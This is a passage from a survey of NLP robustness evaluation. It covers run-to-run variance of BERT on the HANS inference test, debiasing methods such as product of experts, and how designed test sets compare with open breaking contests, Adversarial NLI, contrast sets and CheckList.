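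The runs performed almost the same on MNLI. Their accuracies ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and on average two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. All 100 runs labeled 6,526 of the 9,815 development pairs correctly and 526 incorrectly. One of those 526 is the disputed pair about working on Liddy's campaign, so some of the shared errors may be due to mistakes in MNLI's labels.

On HANS, the same models differed greatly. The table gives accuracy in percent on pairs where the hypothesis doesn't follow from the premise. The standard deviation measures how far a run typically lies from the mean.

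| Non-entailed pairs | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All overlap pairs | 5 | 28 | 55 | 12 |
| – Subject–object swaps | 0 | 19 | 66 | 17 |
| – Prepositional phrases | 4 | 41 | 76 | 18 |
| – Relative clauses | 9 | 33 | 67 | 14 |
| – Conjunctions | 12 | 45 | 72 | 15 |
| – Passives | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| All subsequence pairs | 1 | 5 | 14 | 2 |
| All constituent pairs | 3 | 13 | 24 | 4 |
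| – Clause after "unless" | 14 | 41 | 70 | 12 |

At least one run labeled every subject–object swap as entailment (0.0% correct), while the best run classified 66.2% of them correctly. Scores on the entailed pairs varied little, with every run between 93% and 98% on the lexical overlap pairs.

Earlier experiments had found similar variation on artificial tasks. In one, 50 networks all exceeded 99% on the standard test but ranged from near 0% to over 90% on a test of generalization. Unlike MNLI, those training sets were designed to leave out certain kinds of example. McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that many different solutions fit MNLI equally well, and that the one a training run reaches depends on chance. They expect results to vary less if models have a stronger built-in preference for grammatical rules, or if the training data covers more constructions.

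### What a single run can show

The original HANS paper reported only one BERT run, but its main conclusion still holds. None of the 100 later runs scored much above chance on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, and all scored well below chance on the non-entailed subsequence and constituent pairs.

Its findings about particular constructions are less reliable. Some BERT runs partly learn from MNLI that subjects and objects aren't interchangeable, although the original BERT run rejected none of the subject–object swaps. BERT fails more consistently on passives, where no run rejected more than 4% of the false hypotheses in those examples. The original run rejected half of the false hypotheses taken from "unless" clauses, but another run could easily have rejected 14% or 70%.

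Variation between training runs also affects comparisons between architectures. SPINN scored 11% on the constituent pairs and ESIM scored 1%, a gap that was part of the evidence that parse trees help. But BERT's accuracy on those pairs varies by 21 points across runs. If SPINN and ESIM vary as much, one run of each can't establish that parse trees caused the gap.

A ten-point gain on the overlap pairs could be luck even with five runs per method. With a standard deviation of 12 points, the difference between two single runs of the same method has a standard deviation of 12 × √2, or about 17 points. Averaging five runs of each method lowers that to about 8 points, and averaging 100 lowers it to less than 2.

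### Two groups of runs

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) used the same 100 models to investigate whether the runs differ by degree or fall into distinct kinds. They examined the loss, the measure of error that training is designed to reduce. We can picture the loss as the height of a landscape where each position is a possible setting of a model's weights. Training moves downhill and stops in a valley.

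To find out whether two models lie in the same valley, Juneja and colleagues measured the loss along the straight line between them. If the models have weights θ_A and θ_B, the points on the line are

θ = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α between 0 and 1.

At α = 0.5, every weight is the average of the two models' weights. Each value of α gives a complete model that the researchers could test on MNLI.

They drew these lines among the five runs with the highest accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs and the five with the lowest. The loss stayed low along lines within each group but rose in the middle of lines between the groups. The two groups therefore seem to occupy separate regions of low loss.

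The researchers then computed the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between each pair of models and used a clustering algorithm to sort the models into two groups. Although this procedure used only MNLI data, a model's position relative to the two groups predicted its HANS overlap accuracy. The sharpness of a model's valley, which some researchers associate with poor generalization, was a much weaker predictor.

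Juneja and colleagues call the two kinds of model "generalizing" and "heuristic", but these names are relative, since the groups seem to differ mainly in which shortcut they prefer. The generalizing models, which form the larger group, do better on the lexical overlap pairs but tend to accept any complete clause or phrase from the premise as entailed. The heuristic models behave more as if a sentence were an unordered set of words, and tend to do better on the constituent pairs. The groups' MNLI scores also differ slightly but measurably, so the standard test partly captures the difference.

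Longer training may not move a model out of the wrong group. The researchers followed models through training on another task, detecting duplicate questions. Some models near the boundary moved into the larger group, while those near the center of either group moved closer to that center. If the same holds for MNLI, developers might be able to recognize an unpromising run early and stop it.

In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) looked for the part of the network where the runs diverge. They took the ten best and ten worst runs on the overlap pairs and built hybrids by connecting the early layers of one model directly to the later layers of another. They tested the hybrids on MNLI without further training.

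When the join was in the first three quarters of the network, the hybrids lost almost no accuracy, whichever models they combined. When it was later, hybrids of two good runs or two bad runs still worked, but those that combined a good run with a bad one lost significant accuracy. Brown and colleagues conclude that all the runs build similar features in their early layers and develop a strategy only in the final ones.

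The similarity of the early layers is partly expected, because every run began with the same pre-trained weights and fine-tuning may have changed those layers little. It still fits the Missed Connection Hypothesis of Min and colleagues. If the runs extract much the same information from a sentence, they differ in how they use it to choose a label.

### Training that discounts a known shortcut

Repeating the training until a good run turns up takes a lot of compute, and writing counterexamples takes work. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) instead change how much a model learns from each existing example. They first train a simple model that can use only the shortcut. For HANS, its input consists of features of the words the two sentences share. They then train the main model in combination with this simple model, which stays fixed.

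The simplest combination is a product of experts. For each label *c*, let *p*(*c*) be the main model's probability and *b*(*c*) the shortcut-only model's. The prediction used in training is

p̂(*c*) ∝ *p*(*c*) × *b*(*c*),

where the sign ∝ means that the products are rescaled to add up to 1. At test time, the researchers drop the shortcut-only model and use *p*(*c*) alone.

Suppose the two sentences share all their words, so the shortcut-only model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.9, while the main model gives it 0.5.

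1. The products are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for entailment and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for non-entailment.
2. Dividing by their sum, 0.50, gives training predictions of 0.9 and 0.1.
3. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the true label. If the truth is non-entailment, the loss is −ln 0.1 = 2.30. If it is entailment, the loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.11.

Without the shortcut-only model, the loss would be −ln 0.5 = 0.69 in both cases. Adding it raises the loss on the counterexample and lowers the loss on the ordinary example almost to zero.

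Each example pushes the main model to change in proportion to the probability that the combined prediction gives to the wrong label, which is 0.9 for the non-entailed pair and 0.1 for the entailed one. If nine in ten such pairs are entailments, nine pushes of 0.1 toward "entailment" cancel one push of 0.9 away from it. Training then doesn't teach the main model to favor "entailment" because of the shared words, and the model must learn to separate the pairs by other features. In ordinary training, all ten pushes start at 0.5, nine of them toward "entailment", and the model learns the shortcut. These numbers are realistic, since 89% of the MNLI pairs to which the overlap heuristic applies support it.

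The rule is mathematically justified if the shortcut features and the rest of the example are independent once the label is known. Clark and colleagues tested what happens when they aren't. They put a number at the start of MNLI hypotheses that usually indicated the label, and another at the end that showed whether the first was reliable. When the first number was random, an unbiased model should have assigned a probability of about 33% to the label that number indicated. The model trained with the product assigned only 22.5%, because it had learned to counteract the shortcut-only model when that model was likely to be wrong.

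Their remedy, Learned-Mixin, lets the main model adjust the shortcut-only model's weight on each example by raising *b*(*c*) to a power *g*. When *g* is zero, the shortcut-only model has no effect. In the same experiment, the probability was 34.5%, close to the correct figure. But the main model can set *g* to zero everywhere and learn the shortcut itself. A variant, Learned-Mixin+H, discourages this by adding a penalty when the shortcut's contribution becomes too even across the labels.

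### Comparing the methods on HANS

The table below gives a selection, in percent, of the published results that Min and colleagues collected for several methods in 2020. Two of the methods use a product of experts. One, from *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019), trains the main and shortcut-only models at the same time. He He and colleagues developed the other, DRiFt, independently of Clark's group. The method in the last row needs no description of the shortcut. It gives extra weight to "forgettable" examples, which a simpler recurrent network either failed to learn or learned and then got wrong again.

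| Method | Overall | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Non-entailed: overlap | Non-entailed: subsequence | Non-entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT, 100 runs | 57 | 96 | 99 | 99 | 28 | 5 | 13 |
| DRiFt | 66 | 77 | 71 | 76 | 71 | 41 | 61 |
| Product of experts, trained together | 67 | 94 | 96 | 98 | 62 | 19 | 30 |
| Learned-Mixin+H | 69 | 68 | 84 | 81 | 77 | 45 | 60 |
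| Forgettable examples | 74 | 77 | 91 | 93 | 82 | 41 | 61 |

Every method rejects far more of the non-entailed hypotheses than ordinary BERT does, but most also reject more of the entailed ones. Learned-Mixin+H raised accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs from 28% to 77% but lowered it on the entailed ones from 96% to 68%, so the average of the two rose from 62% to 72.5%. The jointly trained product of experts is less accurate than Learned-Mixin+H on the non-entailed overlap pairs, but its average is higher, at 78%, because it still accepts nearly all the entailed ones. Learned-Mixin+H has the better average on subsequences and constituents.

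Of these methods, the one using forgettable examples had the best average on all three groups. This is encouraging because it needs no prior information about shared words. However, the resulting model rejected 23% of the true overlap hypotheses, compared with 4% for ordinary BERT.

DRiFt and the jointly trained product have almost the same overall score but make different errors. DRiFt accepts about 75% of the true hypotheses and rejects 58% of the false ones, while the other method accepts 96% and rejects 37%. Much of this difference probably comes from their shortcut-only models, since a more confident shortcut-only model makes counterexamples count for more.

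Small gaps in the overall column mean little, because the non-entailed overlap pairs are a sixth of HANS and a standard deviation of 12 points on them alone moves the overall score by 2 points. Different papers also start from different baselines. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* lists Learned-Mixin+H at 66.2%, almost 3 points below the figure in the table, and measures gains against an ordinary BERT that scored about 62% rather than 57%. Against that baseline, Learned-Mixin+H gains 4.3 points and the product of experts gains 4.4. Another method from the same paper, which gives less weight to examples that the shortcut-only model already gets right, gains 7.4.

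### Results from 2026

*UNMASK* automates the search for shortcuts. GPT-4o proposed 625 surface patterns in MNLI, each written as a short program that can check any sentence pair. Statistical tests and the removal of duplicates reduced these to ten. To test whether a trained model uses a pattern, GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label the same. If the model's probability for the label associated with the pattern fell, the pattern counted as a shortcut that the model exploits. By this test, BERT exploits nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa exploits six.

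The researchers then fed the confirmed patterns to a shortcut-only model and trained with a product of experts. The table shows mean accuracy (%) ± standard deviation over three runs.

| Model and training | Non-entailed: overlap | Non-entailed: subsequence | Non-entailed: constituent | All of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 9.5 ± 9.8 | 1.4 ± 1.2 | 5.3 ± 0.9 | 52.4 ± 1.7 |
| BERT, product of experts | 54.3 ± 18.9 | 15.3 ± 2.7 | 29.0 ± 1.9 | 63.8 ± 4.1 |
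| RoBERTa, ordinary | 80.5 ± 5.5 | 30.2 ± 6.7 | 40.7 ± 4.4 | 74.5 ± 1.4 |
| RoBERTa, product of experts | 88.4 ± 2.9 | 36.4 ± 5.1 | 52.0 ± 4.4 | 78.0 ± 1.1 |

The three BERT runs behind the 54.3% scored 37.4%, 50.9% and 74.7%. Even the lowest is well above the average for ordinary training, so the method very likely helps, but how much is uncertain. The spread also makes it hard to judge whether the elaborate search was worthwhile. Three simpler ways of listing shortcuts, each tested with a single random seed, led to scores of about 40% on the overlap pairs. That is about 14 points below UNMASK's average but above its worst run, and the paper warns against reading much into the comparison.

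The paper also states that accuracy on entailed pairs stayed above 97% for every method except one, which removes shortcut information directly from the model's internal features. The paper's reported scores are inconsistent with this. Half of HANS is entailed, so an overall score of 63.8% and an average of 32.9% on the non-entailed pairs imply about 95% on the entailed ones. The same calculation gives over 99% for ordinary BERT. The drop from BERT's accuracy is still small compared with the 27-point gain on the non-entailed pairs.

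Changing the pre-trained model helped more than changing the training method. RoBERTa with ordinary training beat BERT with the product of experts on all three non-entailed groups. It was also more consistent on the overlap pairs. Both models still scored below chance on subsequences.

Gao and colleagues tried to discourage shortcuts in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B by describing them in words. They fine-tuned the models on only 1,000 MNLI examples, and each example appeared in three versions: on its own, after good advice, and after bad advice. The good advice was to use the full meaning of both sentences, and the bad advice was to rely on shared words. The training objective was

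*L* = *L*₀ + λ(*L*₊ − γ*L*₋),

where *L*₀, *L*₊ and *L*₋ are the losses on the three versions. Because *L*₋ has a minus sign, training makes the correct answer less likely after the bad advice. The researchers kept this effect weak by setting γ to 0.1. They gave no advice at test time.

With the new training, accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs rose from 39.2% to 47.5% for Llama and from 45.1% to 50.3% for Qwen, so both models still accepted about half of the false hypotheses. They also still accepted about 99% of the true ones, and their accuracy on MNLI changed little. Putting the good advice in front of the training examples was less effective, giving 42.3% for Llama and 43.4% for Qwen, which is below Qwen's score without any advice. The paper doesn't report how much these results vary between runs, so gains of 5 to 8 points are hard to assess.

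### Methods designed with HANS in view

The researchers who built the models first tested on HANS had not prepared for it, but most of the methods above were designed by people who knew what HANS contains. Clark and colleagues recommend basing the shortcut-only model on features known to stop predicting the label in the test data. In the end-to-end paper, the first four features of that model come from the HANS heuristics. Gao and colleagues use bad advice that names all three heuristics.

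*UNMASK* presents its discovery of the word-overlap shortcut as independent, but its prompt to GPT-4o mentions a check for word overlap as an example of an acceptable pattern. GPT-4o's training data also probably included descriptions of this shortcut.

Clark and colleagues reply in part that HANS is easy to solve by adding similar examples to the training data. They wanted to improve the score using only general knowledge of the strategy a model is likely to adopt. This is a reasonable defense, since their main model never trains on HANS sentences and so can't have memorized the templates. Its success is good evidence that researchers can weaken a shortcut they already know about, but it provides little evidence about shortcuts nobody has identified.

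Choosing a method's settings by its HANS score is harder to defend. Clark and colleagues did this for Learned-Mixin+H because HANS has no separate development set, and they call it an important caveat. Random variation makes the problem worse. Suppose researchers try five equally good settings, and scores on the non-entailed overlap pairs are normally distributed and vary as much as they did in the 100 BERT runs. The best of the five scores can be expected to be about 14 points above the true average by chance.

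*Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020) describes a stricter test. The researchers evaluated each model on both HANS and the MNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, so a model had to avoid two different shortcuts to do well. They reused the settings from their experiments on those MNLI pairs instead of tuning their method on HANS.

Researchers can also avoid specifying the shortcut. In *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020), a deliberately weak model replaces the shortcut-only model in the product of experts. It trains on MNLI like any other classifier and relies heavily on word overlap because its capacity is limited. The main model then improved significantly on the non-entailed HANS pairs but lost a little accuracy on MNLI. Adding the ordinary loss back into the training objective is meant to limit that drop in accuracy.

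Such a method could still depend on HANS if its designers used HANS scores to decide how weak the weak model should be. Clark and colleagues suggest tuning on data with a related but different shift from the training set, though they had no such data for their tasks. Designers could approximate this by choosing settings on some HANS templates and reporting results only on others, much as the original HANS paper withheld templates from training. The withheld templates would still test the same general shortcut, so a stronger check would be a set with different constructions and vocabulary, such as the comparisons by Dasgupta and colleagues.

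## How designed sets differ from open breaking contests

HANS tests for a failure that was chosen before any pairs were written. In an open breaking contest, people try to make a system fail in any way they can think of. Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017) organized one such contest, "Build It Break It, The Language Edition", and describe it in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*. The contest did not test natural language inference, so its scores can't be compared with scores on HANS or the stress tests, but it helped inspire the GLUE diagnostic set.

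### The 2017 contest

According to the Build It, Break It website, the idea for the contest came from a 2016 workshop, where the researcher Chris Dyer said he could construct an example to defeat any model built without linguistic knowledge. Most of the panel agreed. The organizers borrowed the format from a computer security contest.

There were two tasks. In sentiment analysis, a system labels a sentence from a movie review as positive or negative. In the other task, it reads a sentence and a question about who did what, and picks out the words that answer the question. The second task attracted one team of breakers and no outside builders, so nearly all the results concern sentiment. The contest had three rounds:

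1. Builders trained their systems and submitted predictions for about 500 development sentences.
2. Breakers studied these predictions. They then chose sentences from a new collection, wrote a slightly altered version of each, and labeled both versions.
3. Builders ran their unchanged systems on all the sentences, in shuffled order.

Under the contest's rules, a pair of sentences breaks a system if the system labels exactly one of them correctly. The instructions give the example of "I love this movie!" and "I'm mad for this movie!", which are both positive. A system that treats "mad" as a negative word will get only the first one right. The organizers hoped that the difference between the sentences would help identify the cause of the error.

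A breaker team *j* received the score

score(*j*) = (1/*N*) Σ *a*ᵢ × *b*ᵢⱼ/*n*ⱼ,

where *N* is the number of systems, *a*ᵢ is system *i*'s accuracy on the development sentences, *b*ᵢⱼ is the number of the team's pairs that broke it, and *n*ⱼ is the size of the team's submission. Breaking an accurate system therefore earned more than breaking a poor one. The organizers ranked builders by how often they broke and by their F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

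Four teams attacked six sentiment systems, three of which the organizers had added. The table shows detailed results from *BIBI System Description* (Li, Cohn and Baldwin, 2017), converted to percentages of pairs.

| Breaker team | How it made its pairs | Pairs | Average share that broke a system (%) | Official score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utrecht University | By hand | 49 | 74 | 31.17 |
| Ohio State University | By hand | 99 | 73 | 28.66 |
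| University of Melbourne | By program, then filtered by hand | 42 | 51 | 19.28 |
| VTeX (a company) | By program, then selected by hand | 97 | 18 | 7.48 |

Ettinger and colleagues report that 24% to 29% of test cases broke each system. These percentages are apparently shares of sentences, although every break involves two sentences. *Breaking NLP*, by the Ohio State team (Mahler, Cheung and colleagues, 2017), counts pairs instead and reports 72.6%, twice what counting sentences gives for the same submission. If pairs are counted, each system broke on 140 to 164 of about 287, or roughly half.

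That figure is hard to interpret, because a system that guessed between the two labels would also get exactly one sentence right in half the pairs. A system that ignored small edits would do even worse on some submissions. In 87 of Ohio State's 99 pairs, the edit reversed the sentiment, so a system that gave both sentences the same label would break on all 87. The other 12 pairs kept the sentiment, and none broke more than half the systems.

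### Comparison with the designed sets

| | 2017 contest | Breaking NLI | Stress tests | GLUE diagnostic set | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes | Competing teams | A program, from researchers' word lists | A program, from researchers' rules | Researchers, by hand | A program, from researchers' templates |
| Target system | Yes, breakers saw its predictions | None | One model's errors suggested the tests | None | None |
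| Weakness named beforehand | No | Word relations | Six suspected causes of error | 33 phenomena, not all expected to be hard | Three heuristics |
| Examples per phenomenon | Often one or two | 60 to 1,147 per category | Thousands | Few (30 for downward monotone) | 10,000 per heuristic |
| Control of other cues | Small edits, loosely enforced | One changed word, familiar vocabulary | Fixed phrases and rules | Small edits, both directions, a hypothesis-only check | Complete overlap in every pair, balanced labels, familiar vocabulary |
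| Who settles the label | The breakers | Three crowdworkers | The rule, with a sample checked by people | The researchers | The template |

Of these sets, the stress tests are closest to a contest because they started from one model's errors. HANS started from a hypothesis about what models would learn from MNLI's training data. The GLUE diagnostic set started from a list of linguistic phenomena, with no prediction about which ones models would get wrong.

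Researchers can test later models on all of these collections, including the contest pairs, which the organizers released. But the breakers wrote their pairs to defeat systems from 2017. A newer system may handle those pairs and still have weaknesses that only new breakers could find.

### What each method can find

The main advantage of a contest is that no single designer has to foresee every failure. In *Breaking Sentiment Analysis of Movie Reviews*, the Utrecht team of Staliūnaitė and Bonfil (2017) made a sentence of insults positive by ending it with the grade "A+", and every system misclassified it. They suspect that the systems discard such characters before processing the text. Ohio State's team put quotation marks around "terrific" to make the praise sarcastic. A list of linguistic phenomena might well leave out letter grades and punctuation. Naik and colleagues found no obvious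 cause for at least a fifth of the errors they studied, and none of their stress tests covers those errors.

A contest provides little evidence about any one weakness. Ohio State submitted only two pairs with sarcastic quotation marks. Both broke all six systems, which suggests a weakness, but a system that breaks on only half of such pairs would still break on both a quarter of the time. Mahler and colleagues did not test whether differences between their strategies were statistically significant, partly because they weren't sure that their examples were representative. They asked for a larger pool of sentences in future contests, so that breakers could write more examples of each construction.

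The overall break rate in an open contest depends heavily on the breakers. The same six systems broke on 74% of Utrecht's pairs and 18% of VTeX's. Each submission also mixes many kinds of edit, so neither percentage measures how well a system handles a particular phenomenon, such as sarcasm or comparisons.

Many pairs also contain more than one change. Utrecht's breakers replaced "Shakespearean" with "EL James-ian" and, later in the same sentence, Samuel Beckett and Dostoyevsky with "Paulo Coelho quotes". Either change could make a system fail on the altered sentence. Ettinger and colleagues concluded that future contests would need a clearer definition of a minimal pair and an outside check that submissions meet it.

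They also found some of the breakers' labels questionable. For example, Ohio State labeled "This is not one of the worst movies of the year" negative, though some readers would take it as faint praise. Staliūnaitė and Bonfil acknowledge that others might not always share their judgments. The organizers suggest asking outside annotators to settle labels that builders or other breakers dispute.

A designed set can support a much more specific claim than an open contest can. Because HANS keeps word overlap constant and balances the labels, BERT's failure on it was good evidence about one suspected shortcut. But the same regularity lets a model learn the templates. HANS also can't reveal weaknesses unrelated to shared words, however serious.

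### Adversarial NLI, between the two

*Adversarial NLI* (ANLI) applies the contest's approach to natural language inference on a much larger scale. The writers are crowdworkers, who see the model's answer as soon as they submit a hypothesis. They worked as follows:

1. A worker received a premise of several sentences and a label, and wrote a hypothesis to which that label should apply.
2. The model labeled the pair, and the worker saw the probability it gave to each label.
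3. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds.
4. If the model was wrong, the worker explained why it might have failed, and two other people labeled the pair. If they disagreed, a third person decided.

The development and test sets contain only pairs that the model got wrong and that passed this check. The training set also includes pairs that the model got right. In the premise of one pair, a crowd at a rugby match chants the name of a goose that has run onto the field. This entails the hypothesis that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name, but the model labeled the pair "neutral".

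The researchers collected three rounds of examples and trained a stronger model after each of the first two. The first target was the large version of BERT, trained on SNLI and MNLI. The second and third rounds each targeted a group of RoBERTa models, and the system picked one at random for each turn. The researchers also trained these models on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and on the earlier rounds. The premises in the first two rounds came from Wikipedia, and the third round added news, fiction, transcripts and how-to guides.

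| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test pairs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Written pairs that were confirmed model errors (%) | 18.3 | 8.1 | 8.6 |
| Average attempts per premise | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

The target models became harder to fool. On Wikipedia premises alone, the share of confirmed errors fell to 6.9% in the third round. The next table gives the first published accuracies, in percent. Guessing would score about 33%.

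| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MNLI matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI, MNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 86.7 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 90.8 |
| BERT | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, ANLI | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 | 86.0 |
| XLNet | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, ANLI | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 89.6 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, ANLI | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 91.0 |

The set stayed difficult for years. The best of the language models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested on it in 2026 scored 78%.

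ANLI has far more examples than the 2017 contest, and other people confirm the labels of its test pairs, but it doesn't isolate causes any better. An expert sorted 500 development pairs from each round by the kinds of inference they require, and many require several. The goose pair, for instance, requires both background knowledge and working out what "its" refers to. More than half of the pairs in every round require outside facts or additional reasoning.

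ANLI's collection procedure doesn't control other cues either. A RoBERTa model that saw only the hypotheses scored at or below chance on the three rounds when trained on SNLI and MNLI. With ANLI and FEVER added to its training data, it scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8%. The cues from SNLI and MNLI thus didn't work on ANLI, but the new data contained its own cues. On the last two rounds, a RoBERTa that also saw the premises scored less than three points higher.

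### Bias toward the target model

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) object to collecting test data with a model in the loop, because this can bias the data toward that model's failures. BERT's score of zero in the first round is an extreme case, because the test set contains only pairs that this BERT model got wrong. The 47.6-point gap between it and RoBERTa is therefore a poor measure of how much better RoBERTa is. On MNLI, the gap is about four points.

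The later rounds show a smaller effect in the same direction. With the same training data, RoBERTa beats XLNet on MNLI and on the first round, but XLNet leads by 1.8 and 3.9 points on the two rounds that workers wrote against RoBERTa. These leads are small for test sets of this size. BERT scores slightly below RoBERTa on these rounds when both have the same training data. *Adversarial NLI* describes BERT as outperforming the RoBERTa targets, but that BERT model had trained on examples from the same rounds and the targets had not.

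The 2017 contest is further evidence of this bias. Melbourne's program learned which words to change by attacking the team's own sentence-based network. Its pairs broke that network 33 times out of 42, but broke each of the other five systems only 17 to 23 times. The two handwritten submissions also broke the network more often than most of its rivals, but only slightly.

Still, different models share many failures. BERT, trained only on SNLI and MNLI, scored below chance on the ANLI rounds written against RoBERTa. Ettinger and colleagues also found that most successful pairs tended to break several systems at once. ANLI is therefore better evidence of weaknesses across a family of models than of one model's superiority over another. This caution applies less strongly to the stress tests, because Naik and colleagues used their model's errors only to choose what to test, not to select individual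 examples.

Training on openly collected examples can also improve accuracy on designed tests. Adding ANLI to RoBERTa's training data raised its accuracy from 62.1% to 80.6% on the numerical stress test and from 81.6% to 85.9% on the matched antonym test. *Adversarial NLI* also lists gains on the negation and word overlap tests, but RoBERTa's scores on those changed by less than one point. The numerical gain is hard to interpret because three surface rules solve most of that test.

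### Contrast sets and CheckList

Two designs from 2020 combine features of both approaches. Gardner and colleagues proposed one of them, contrast sets, in which experts make small edits to examples from an existing test set that usually change the correct answer. As in the 2017 contest, the original and edited versions stay together, but the editors work from a list of phenomena and don't look at a model's answers while they write. A model counts as consistent on a contrast set only if it gets every version right, so getting both sentences of a pair wrong is a failure, which it was not in the contest.

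Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets, though not for SNLI or MNLI. On DROP, which tests reasoning about numbers in a passage, a strong model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2, and it was consistent on only 39% of the sets. On movie reviews, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, while people scored about 94% on both versions. Writing an edited example usually took one to three minutes. The researchers stress that a contrast set can reveal a model's failures but can't prove that it has none, because no one can write every possible variation of a sentence.

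*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presented CheckList, a method and software tool that helps people write their own tests. It suggests general abilities to examine, such as handling negation or the order of events, and three ways to test each one. A tester can write simple examples with known answers, make changes that should not affect the answer, or make changes that should shift it in a known direction. Templates turn one idea into hundreds of examples. The researchers applied CheckList to sentiment analysis, duplicate question detection and reading comprehension. Google's commercial sentiment system failed on 54% of simple sentences like "The food is not poor".

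A small experiment with CheckList suggests that people search more widely when they have a list to start from. Eighteen people with experience in language processing, in three groups of six, spent two hours testing a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. The table gives averages per person.

| Help provided | Tests written | Abilities tested | Examples per test | Significant bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
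| None | 5.8 | 3.2 | 7 | 2.2 |
| List of abilities | 10.2 | 7.5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| List and templates | 13.5 | 7.8 | 198 | 6.2 |

The list alone more than doubled the number of bugs found. Participants without it mostly tested vocabulary, synonyms and robustness to small changes, and often overlooked other abilities entirely. Most of them had never worked on this task, and they had no rival team to beat, so experienced breakers might search more widely without the list. Templates helped participants find fewer additional bugs but many more examples of each, which the 2017 contest lacked.
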